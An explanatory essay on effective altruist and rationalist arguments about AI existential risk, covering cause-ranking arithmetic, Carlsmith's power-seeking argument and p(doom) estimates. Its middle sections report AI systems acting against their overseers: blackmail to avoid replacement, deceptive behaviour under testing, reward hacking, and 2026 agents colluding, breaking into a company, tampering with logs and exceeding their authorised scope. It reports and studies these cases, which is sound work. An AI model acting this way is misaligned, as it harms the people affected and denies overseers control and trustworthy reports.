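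By 2024, two developments had made Toby Ord more optimistic about climate change. Many of the direst forecasts assume a very high emissions path called RCP 8.5, and the world is clearly on a lower one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had also narrowed its estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause, from a likely range of 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The narrower range made both the best and the worst outcomes less likely, but existential risk comes from the worst. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* thought the climate picture was "mixed" too, given a run of exceptionally hot years. Another replied that the measurements were still within the range that climate models predict.

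80,000 Hours and John Halstead, who has studied climate change from a longtermist standpoint, reach much the same conclusion as Ord. They regard climate change as grave but unlikely to end humanity, and point out that governments and businesses already spend a lot of money addressing it. Even so, in 2020 extreme climate risks were among the seven problems 80,000 Hours recommended people work on.

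The three factors can make the gap look very large. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world spends $500 million a year on AI safety and $1 trillion on climate change, and that doubling the spending on either problem would remove 1% of its existential risk.

| | AI safety | Climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: existential risk if nobody solves the problem (Ord) | 10% | 0.1% |
| Tractability: share solved by doubling resources | 1% | 1% |
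| Neglectedness: increase in resources from an extra $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Cut in existential risk from an extra $1 million | 2 in a million | 1 in 100 billion |

The donation to AI safety comes out 200,000 times better, from a factor of 100 for scale multiplied by a factor of 2,000 for neglectedness.

That ratio is too rough to take literally. 80,000 Hours says its own scores sometimes imply 10,000-fold differences between problems, and it doesn't believe the real differences are so large. It also warns that people can make a cause look better by defining it narrowly, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. The table breaks this rule by counting only the existential part of climate change under scale but all climate spending under neglectedness, including money for wind farms that people would want anyway. Research into extreme warming might be as neglected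 as AI safety, and comparing AI safety with that research would remove most of the factor of 2,000.

Scoring AI risk and climate change as equally tractable overstates how tractable AI risk is, because engineers already know many ways to cut emissions and nobody has shown how to align a superintelligence. Counting only existential risk also leaves out the people whom heat, floods and failed harvests will kill. Those deaths are most of the case for working on climate change for anyone who cares mainly about people alive today.

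### The case without future generations

Someone who cares only about people now alive can use the same method and measure scale in present lives. Bed nets are a good standard of comparison because their effects are well understood. GiveWell estimated in 2021 that $5,000 spent on them could save a life, so $1 million saves about 200 people. With eight billion people alive, $1 million spent on AI safety does equally well if it cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by:

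200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 40 million

Whether it can do this depends on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. The table below again assumes that the world already spends $500 million a year.

| Chance that AI kills everyone now alive | Share of that risk removed by doubling spending | Lives saved per extra $1 million | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 16,000 | about $63 |
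| 1% | 1% | 1,600 | $625 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 160 | $6,250 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 16 | $62,500 |

AI safety does better than bed nets in the top two rows and worse in the bottom two. A person can therefore put AI first without caring about distant generations, but only if they believe that the danger is substantial and that money can reduce it. The top row probably overstates what follows from Ord's estimate. His 10% covers a whole century, during which most people now alive will die of other causes, and it includes catastrophes that people would survive. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 20 years has a better reason to use that row.

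Bed nets also mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, which narrows AI's lead slightly. The difference in evidence matters more, because researchers have measured how many deaths bed nets prevent, while the 1% and 0.1% in the second column are guesses. If extra spending on AI safety achieves nothing, it saves no lives, however large the danger is.

### Thorstad's corrections

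David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that even if the impersonal view is right, longtermists greatly overstate the value of preventing extinction. He made this case in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), and the journal *Ethics* published a version as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

One of his targets is a claim that Bostrom made in 2013. If a billion people lived on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, there would be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom inferred that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives:

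10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

Thorstad objects that humanity would have to survive the risk of extinction again every century, and a billion years contains ten million centuries. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need the risk to fall to about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Bostrom's apparently tiny change would therefore require a huge improvement in safety, most of it by people who haven't been born.

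Thorstad also criticises models that deal with one danger and ignore the rest. If the total risk is *r* in every century, humanity can expect to survive for (1 − *r*) ÷ *r* more centuries, which is four centuries at a 20% risk. William MacAskill has described a future of 50 quadrillion people, but that level of risk would reduce the expected number to about 40 billion.

Thorstad applies this to an imagined $250 billion programme that would lower the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated in their most favourable model that it would cost between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved. Thorstad assumes that the total risk is 20% per century and that the programme lowers it only in this century. With those assumptions, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, while the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

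It follows that work on existential risk is worth less if the world stays very dangerous, because those it saves today will probably have a short future. Thorstad had already defended this result in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022). It is odd because people usually argue for such work by saying that the world is very dangerous.

His remaining correction is to estimates of future population, which longtermists often base on how many people a planet or galaxy could support. Demographers instead try to predict how many children people will have. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and the average in many countries is well below two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if such trends continue, no more than 20 to 30 billion more people will be born. Thorstad accepts that digital minds could change this, since designers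 could program them to multiply.

Longtermists mostly reply that the danger won't stay high. Ord believes humanity is in a short and unusually dangerous period, which he calls the Precipice. He expects it to last a few centuries at most, ending either in a catastrophe or when people bring the risk down and keep it low. A commenter on Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* found his assumptions too gloomy, because even a one in 10,000 risk in each century would make it almost impossible to survive for ten billion years.

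Defenders add that they only need some chance of a safe future. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people could ever make extinction practically impossible, and a 10% chance that they would get that far without another disaster. Dividing Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives by 100 still leaves 10¹⁴, far more than any health charity could save. Thorstad agrees that a lasting fall in risk would make the expected value enormous again, but he doubts it will happen. I think the defenders' reply works only for people who find such a fall reasonably likely.

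Even on Thorstad's terms, AI safety can still come out ahead. Assume that Ord's one in six risk recurs every century and that ten billion people live in each century that humanity survives. By Thorstad's formula, removing 1% of this century's AI risk is worth:

10 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 ÷ (1/6) = 60 million lives

If $500 million buys that reduction, each life saved costs about $8. Thorstad's corrections remove the astronomical numbers, but the ranking still depends on a guess about what $500 million can achieve.

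### Tiny chances and wide margins of error

Expected value is also a questionable guide when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes huge, as "Pascal's Mugging" showed. With 10³⁸ lives at stake, a one in 10³⁰ chance of saving them has an expected value of 100 million lives. A donor who maximises expected value should prefer that chance to saving ten million people for certain. Philosophers call the willingness to take such gambles fanaticism, and some, including Bradley Monton, argue that people should not always maximise expected value.

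Those who work on AI usually answer that a 10% risk isn't tiny. They are right, but a single donor can reduce that risk only by a tiny amount. In the most favourable row of the bed-net comparison, a $5,000 donation lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100 million. That donation will almost certainly save nobody, whereas the same money spent on bed nets would probably save a child.

Small contributions can add up, however. On the same assumptions, 500 donors who gave $1 million each would together cut the risk by one in a thousand, and it would be strange for all of them to hold back because each one's share was small. This defence works when the combined effect is large enough to matter, but it can't justify pursuing a one in 10³⁰ chance. Some longtermists accept fanaticism and even appeal to the possibility of infinite value. But then every action has some chance of an infinite payoff,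 and expected value can no longer rank actions.

In the October 2026 editorial that Hindustan Times republished, The Economist complained that even a small chance of extinction outweighs the needs of people alive today. It also objected to the margins of error, arguing that nobody can reliably weigh the interests of billions of people now, let alone add in future populations, discount rates and technological progress.

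Estimates of the danger vary enormously. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments shouldn't rely on such forecasts at all. Ranking dangers by rough guesses makes the problem worse, because the danger ranked first is likely to be one that somebody overestimated.

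80,000 Hours had conceded much of this years before the editorial. Its guide says that different assumptions can greatly alter the scores, and that common sense should temper them. It argues that scoring is still worthwhile because writing down numbers exposes hidden assumptions, and because problems often differ so much that even inaccurate measurements are useful. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times better than another. Even in the most favourable row, AI safety scores only 80 times better than bed nets.

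If AI safety's estimated lead over other causes is large enough, it can still rank first when its benefits are overestimated, but not when the work does more harm than good. The Economist noted that effective altruists helped to start AI companies in the hope that careful people would develop the technology, but that these companies probably sped it up by adding competition. If that raised the risk of extinction, the same stakes that make AI safety look so valuable would make the mistake equally harmful.

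## The argument that AI systems could turn on their makers

Most effective altruists and rationalists who fear an AI catastrophe imagine roughly the same sequence of events. A company trains an AI system that plans, does research and persuades people better than any human expert. The training leaves the system with goals that differ from what the company intended. It can achieve those goals more fully if nobody interferes, so it behaves well until it, or a large group of systems like it, is strong enough to take control.

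The system doesn't have to be conscious or hate anyone for this to happen. Having a goal here means only that it picks actions that tend to produce a particular result, as a chess program picks moves that tend to win. Nick Bostrom worked out most of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, split a version of it into six premises and estimated the probability of each.

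### Intelligence does not bring good goals with it

Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The young Yudkowsky had assumed the opposite when he expected a superintelligent machine to be supremely moral. Carlsmith gives the example of a program designed to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, but wouldn't make it try to win or give up chess to relieve poverty, however well it understood what people mean by "good".

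The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that any actual AI system would have bad goals. Carlsmith credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point that high intelligence and certain goals might still tend to go together in practice. Language models learn about human values from an enormous amount of human writing, which Ord counted as an encouraging sign. But if Bostrom is right, developers can't count on intelligence to make a system safe and have to get its goals right some other way.

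### Most goals are easier to achieve with power

Bostrom also argued that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, which he called "instrumental convergence". His best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would make fewer if someone switched it off or changed its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. It also has a reason to acquire money, metal and energy, most of which people own or need, because it could use them to make more paperclips.

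The people who make this argument don't expect to fix a misaligned system as they would fix other faulty machines, because a capable system with reasons to keep its goals would work against them. Carlsmith compares it with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study by Anthropic, tested AI models for self-preservation. Researchers gave the company's model Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and that he was having an affair. In 96% of runs, the model tried to blackmail him. The researchers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. The experiment shows that a model can act to preserve itself under pressure, but gives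 little evidence of how often one would.

How strong these incentives are depends on the goal. A system that has to book a flight by five o'clock has little use for more power. The argument is strongest for systems with large, open-ended goals that take years to achieve, because they have time to benefit from the power they gain.

### Training rewards behaviour and can't install goals directly

Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing a goal into it. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes the numbers bit by bit so that the system's outputs score better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Paul Christiano helped to invent at OpenAI, the score comes from people's judgements of the system's answers. With or without human feedback, the score depends on what the system does, and its developers can't tell what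 it is aiming at by inspecting the numbers.

The score an AI system is trained to maximize may not match what its developers want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the program drove the boat in circles, hitting the same targets again and again. The boat crashed and caught fire along the way, but the program scored about 20% more than human players.

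Even a perfect score wouldn't show which goal a system had learned, because different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, illustrate this with evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar provided energy. Their descendants invented sweeteners that taste good but provide almost no energy.

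Training can also change a system in ways that nobody planned. In 2025 Owain Evans and his colleagues trained a language model on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Evans calls this "emergent misalignment", and told BetaKit in *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* that the alignment problem "is not solved". The experiment is good evidence that developers can't reliably predict what a model will learn, but weaker evidence of hidden goals, since the new behaviour was visible to anyone who questioned the model.

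Christiano told reporters that human feedback is very hard to scale up and will probably break down at some point as systems improve, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. People can reward good work only if they can recognise it, and he expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow.

### A misaligned system might behave well while people are watching

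If a weak system revealed that it had the wrong goals, its developers would retrain it or switch it off. Bostrom argued that a misaligned system with enough foresight would therefore cooperate until it was strong enough to win, and only then act on its goals. He called this the "treacherous turn".

It would make safety tests much less informative. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that a system is misaligned. An aligned system always passes the test, but a misaligned one passes 90% of the time because it recognises that it is being tested. By the same Bayesian reasoning as in the cancer example, the chance that a system which passes is misaligned is:

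(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 18%

The developers have learned almost nothing from the test. If a misaligned system passed only 10% of the time, a pass would lower the chance of misalignment to about 2%.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which measured how often AI models took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations covering more than 180 simulated environments, OpenAI's model o3 took such actions 13% of the time. Training it to reason about a set of rules against deception cut the rate to 0.4%.

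However, the models' written reasoning often included statements that they were probably in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better ability to recognise tests. The study shows that current models can tell when people are evaluating them and that this changes their behaviour, but not that o3 was hiding a long-term plan, which a treacherous turn would require.

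Carlsmith thinks this kind of deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. A system would have to care about what happened after testing, expect to gain from being released, and go undetected by people looking for this behaviour.

### Many such systems could overpower people

People often support this step by pointing out that the fate of chimpanzees depends on humans, mainly because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer the development of AI.

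Carlsmith puts more weight on the practical ways AI systems could gain power. They could earn or steal money, pay people to work for them, sway politics, break into computers and take over automated factories or weapons. Copies of one system might coordinate better than any human organisation does. Much of this could be peaceful at first, since a system that sells useful services also gains influence. Carlsmith also recognises that some kinds of science need laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that the world's infrastructure is built for human use. Both limits would weaken as people automated more of the economy.

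Bostrom worried most about a single system that improved itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. Karnofsky's doubts in 2012 were partly about whether AI would advance so suddenly. Carlsmith's version of the argument requires neither a sudden jump nor a single dominant system. Gradual progress therefore wouldn't refute it, though it would give people more time to respond.

### Carlsmith's six premises

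Carlsmith's argument covers systems that make plans and carry them out, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as research, hacking or military strategy. He estimated how likely each premise was to come true by 2070 if the earlier ones did. The last column below shows the running product of these probabilities.

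| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
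| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore estimated the risk at about 5%. He thought the figure should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher, to allow for similar catastrophes that didn't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His doubts about the middle premises come mostly from how people might respond. Ordinary testing should expose many problems, and fear of lawsuits or regulation should discourage companies from releasing doubtful systems. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still fall far short of humanity permanently losing control. But he expects the least careful developers to take the risk anyway and pressure the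 others to keep up.

Because the result is a product, doubling any one probability doubles it:

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such systems are certain to be feasible | 7.9% |
| They are certain to be feasible, with strong incentives to build them | 9.9% |
| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build: 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| Chance that safe systems are much harder to build: 10% instead of 40% | 1.3% |
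| Chance that the damage grows into permanent loss of power: 10% instead of 40% | 1.3% |

AI companies now sell agents that plan and act, and they are spending heavily to improve them. A reader who considers the first two premises practically settled but otherwise agrees with Carlsmith would put the risk at about 10%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, he got results from about 1% to 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the risk with, many of them friends, were already concerned about it.

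Critics disagree about whether his method overstates or understates the risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), complained that people who fear AI build a long chain of reasoning and add "one dubious assumption after another". If he is right, each extra step should lower one's confidence in the conclusion. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland worried instead that breaking catastrophe into steps could bias estimates downwards. He thought it might be better to ask what has to happen for people to reach a safe position. Soares had made a similar objection.

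If safety required five things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of safety would be only about a third. The same person might find those five figures as reasonable as the six that led Carlsmith to estimate about a 5% risk of catastrophe. Carlsmith was aware of the problem and reworked his argument with three premises. He again got about 5%, but admitted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of six.

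### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are almost certain

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. For that reason, they want governments to ban its development.

Their claim assumes that somebody does build one, so it should be compared with Carlsmith's result once his first two premises are certain, which is still only about 10%. To reach 95%, the four remaining premises would have to average almost 99% each. Both sides agree that losing control would be a catastrophe, so they disagree about how likely it is that safe systems are much harder to build, that dangerous ones would end up in use, and that people would fail to stop them.

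Yudkowsky and Soares think safe systems are difficult to build because training produces goals more or less by accident, and very few of the possible goals would allow people to survive. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible attempts to gain power might help a lot. In his view, a system with imperfect goals might be safe enough if it never seeks power in the situations it actually meets.

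They differ most about whether people could learn from failures. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom that trial and error won't work. Engineers lost many rockets before they could build reliable ones, but safety methods tested only on weaker systems would have to work the first time on a superintelligence. Carlsmith imagines a series of increasingly serious accidents, followed by product recalls, new laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors.

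They also have different systems in mind. Carlsmith's need to beat the best humans at only some important tasks, so people might well defeat them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare fighting a system that is far better than people at everything to playing a much stronger chess program, whose moves you can't predict but which you know will win. If people get several years with systems like Carlsmith's before a superintelligence arrives, they have a chance to learn how to control them. If they get only months, his reasons for hope are much weaker. But even a very short gap wouldn't by itself justify near-certainty of catastrophe, which also requires almost every plausible result of training to be lethal.

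### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, most of this argument was theoretical. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in how people specify their tasks, but no public example of a misaligned system seeking power.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They also tampered with logs, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). OpenAI didn't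 notice until Hugging Face told it, as Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. This fits the argument about training very well, because the agents were pursuing a score in a way their developers hadn't intended. The incident also shows that hundreds of systems can work together without permission and escape notice for a while. But if METR is right, the agents were seeking information about a test, not lasting control. Christiano has described the harm from this and similar incidents as very small.

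Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who lectures at Stanford, drew no alarming conclusion from the incident. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he compared extinction by AI to an alien invasion, saying he couldn't rule out either but saw no reason to worry about them. The comparison seems too dismissive, because nobody has seen aliens do anything, whereas AI agents have already attacked a real company against their developers' wishes.

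The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for similar behaviour in simulations. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cybersecurity filters turned off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that in another AISI test, a Claude agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source package.

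The AISI figures show that a capable agent may go far beyond its instructions to get a task done, and that the newer of the two models did so more often, but two models are too few to establish a trend. The tests don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use with the filters on, or whether the model had any aim beyond finishing its task.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). This supports Carlsmith's premise that safe systems are harder to build, since a leading company had built a very capable system and couldn't make it stay within its limits. But testing exposed the problem and the company gave up a valuable release, which is the kind of response Carlsmith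 hoped would prevent a disaster. Other companies might not do the same, and tests might not catch a system that was better at hiding its behaviour.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave the most detailed recent statement of the argument in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. After leaving OpenAI, he founded the Alignment Research Center and then led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, but spoke only for himself (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026).

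He told the audience that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

In the first lecture he argued that current training produces systems that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the systems sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thought the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents showed no sign of seeing people as obstacles or wanting to take complete control. He considered the available fixes promising but incomplete.

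The strength of his case depends on how likely those missing elements are to appear. A system that pursues a high score has a reason to take over the computer that awards it, and might then try to stop people from taking the computer back. That is a plausible extension of what happened in July, but nobody has seen an AI system take the last step.

The second lecture was about whether such an attempt could succeed. Christiano expects something like Good's intelligence explosion, as AI systems take over more of the research that improves them. He cited a set of tasks that take freelance workers about ten hours. AI systems now completed about 40% of them acceptably, up from fewer than 2% a year earlier. He said that if recent progress continued, within four years there could be billions of systems that think far faster than people and outperform the best people at everything, according to BetaKit's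 *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). The third lecture was about what governments and companies could do to reduce the risk.

Christiano has no mathematical model behind his estimates and said that any number is a matter of personal judgement. He thought a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes for much better odds because he doesn't expect them to go that fast. Infobae noted that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. A listener could easily leave the lectures with a much higher figure in mind.

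### Pinker and Alexander

Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI, and Pinker declined. In September 2026, Pinker published an open letter in *Quillette* explaining why he doubted the danger, and Alexander replied on his blog.

Pinker argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In his view, people who fear superintelligence instead treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to humans to machines and ends in omniscience.

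Alexander answered that his argument only needs "intelligence" in the ordinary sense, in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation improves on the last and nothing limits AI to the human level, AI will eventually pass it. He recalled an argument from 2022. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had pointed out that the GPT models of the time couldn't add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 handled the sum easily.

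Alexander also cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. He compared Pinker's argument to a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because size has several dimensions. A snake may be longer than a person but thinner, yet a cruise ship is bigger than both.

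Alexander makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become. But his remark about experiments is still a reason to expect delays, because even a brilliant system may need months of laboratory work to develop a weapon or a drug. And even if AI will become more capable than people, it doesn't follow that it will act against them.

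Pinker's other main objection is that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and assume that a system would pursue one goal to an insane degree (IT之家, *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*). He had earlier mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Rationalists who discussed that remark under *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had overlooked instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with no love of power could still seek it as a means to some other goal.

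That answers the point about domination well, but not the one about single-mindedness. A system with many modest goals, including staying within its instructions, would gain much less from seizing power than a single-minded one. The Hugging Face agents pursued a score far past the point where a sensible employee would have stopped, so extreme behaviour can arise from an ordinary task. It is much less clear whether such behaviour would persist over years.

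Pinker takes some risks from AI seriously, including bioterrorism, cyber-attacks and poorly controlled agents, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He was surprised by how recklessly AI companies have released their products. His practical advice is closer to Alexander's than the tone of their exchange suggests, though Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI development.

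### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a broader alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades. After a method is invented, people still have to build products around it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

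Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, saying that a system can do only what people and institutions allow. Companies can restrict its access, monitor its actions, keep records and install automatic cut-offs, as they already do with other hazardous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a real paperclip maximiser would fail long before it could threaten anyone. It would have to prove itself in smaller jobs before a company put it in charge of a factory, and its literal reading of instructions would soon cause obvious trouble.

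This is a strong answer to crude versions of the paperclip story but a weaker one to the treacherous turn, since a system that understood the situation would do well in the smaller jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor take this kind of deception more seriously and regard it as an engineering problem. They would rely on several independent defences so that safety doesn't depend on a system having the right goals.

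Both sides can cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, but the isolation failed and an outside company raised the alarm. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a security failure that should be fixed with better security. Carlsmith worries that precautions cost money and make products less useful, so companies that skimp on them gain an advantage.

The slow spread of AI through the economy is also less reassuring if the danger begins inside AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research within days, without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Christiano now puts the chance that this leads to sustained acceleration at about two-thirds, up from one half two months earlier, though he says the data behind the estimate are poor. If that acceleration happens, the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would have to work at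 a handful of companies within a few years, against systems improving faster than the people guarding them could learn.

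## How likely they think catastrophe is, and how soon

Members of both communities often sum up their view of the danger as p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Well-known members have given figures from about 1% to above 95%. Much of that spread is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions.

### Why two figures often can't be compared

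People disagree about what counts as doom. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, said in 2026 that he saw about a 35% chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would have about a 25% chance of leading to human extinction. The chance of a takeover that ends in extinction is then:

0.35 × 0.25 = about 9%

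Shlegeris could honestly give either number as his p(doom). Paul Christiano also had two possible answers in April 2023. He saw about a 20% chance of an AI takeover, and about a 50% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The *Independent* put the 50% in its headline.

Estimates also depend on the period they cover. A steady risk of 2% a year adds up to 18% over ten years and 87% over a century, so a figure for the next decade and a figure for 2100 may reflect the same view. Some figures are also conditional. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the risk at 50% if somebody builds a superintelligence. A person who agreed with him and saw a 40% chance of that happening would put the overall risk at 20%.

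People also differ in how far they trust their own arguments. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) describes his first estimate, from 2025. He assigned probabilities to 11 claims and got 37.5%, which seemed far too high to him. He then adjusted for possible biases and for considerations his model had left out, and ended up at 3.38%. These adjustments divided the odds by about 17, so they affected the answer more than most of the claims did. A year later his estimate was 17.42%, partly because he had changed his mind about some of the claims.

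Even the format of a question can change the answer. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents had to give a percentage. When they were asked for a "1 in X" chance instead, the median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Few people seem to have a settled probability in mind when they answer.

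### Figures from named members

Most of the figures below come from interviews, debates and online posts, not from worked calculations.

| Person | Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, AI researchers | about 1% | November 2023 | AI takeover |
| William MacAskill | 1–10% | March 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AI |
| Evan Hubinger, alignment lead at Anthropic | more than 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction within a decade |
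| Liam Robins | 17.42% | August 2026 | Existential catastrophe from AI, after adjustments |
| Buck Shlegeris | about 35% | 2026 | AI takeover within ten years |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, rationalist blogger | 70% | September 2025 | Doom, not further defined |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 70–80% | April 2025 | Doom, not further defined |
| Andrew Critch, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality | 85% | November 2024 | Doom, not further defined |

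Ord's 10% for the coming century and Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% are near the lower end of the range, while Yudkowsky's figure is above 95%. Differences in definition can't explain this range. Belrose and Pope's 1% and Shlegeris's 35% both refer to a takeover, so they disagree about how likely the same outcome is.

Belrose and Pope's reason is that developers can inspect and alter an AI system in ways that nobody can with a human brain. Developers can read its internal numbers, run it thousands of times on the same question and adjust it after every mistake. Parents and governments pass on their values with much weaker tools. People who fear misalignment reply that developers still can't read a system's goals from its numbers, and that training may only teach the system to look good.

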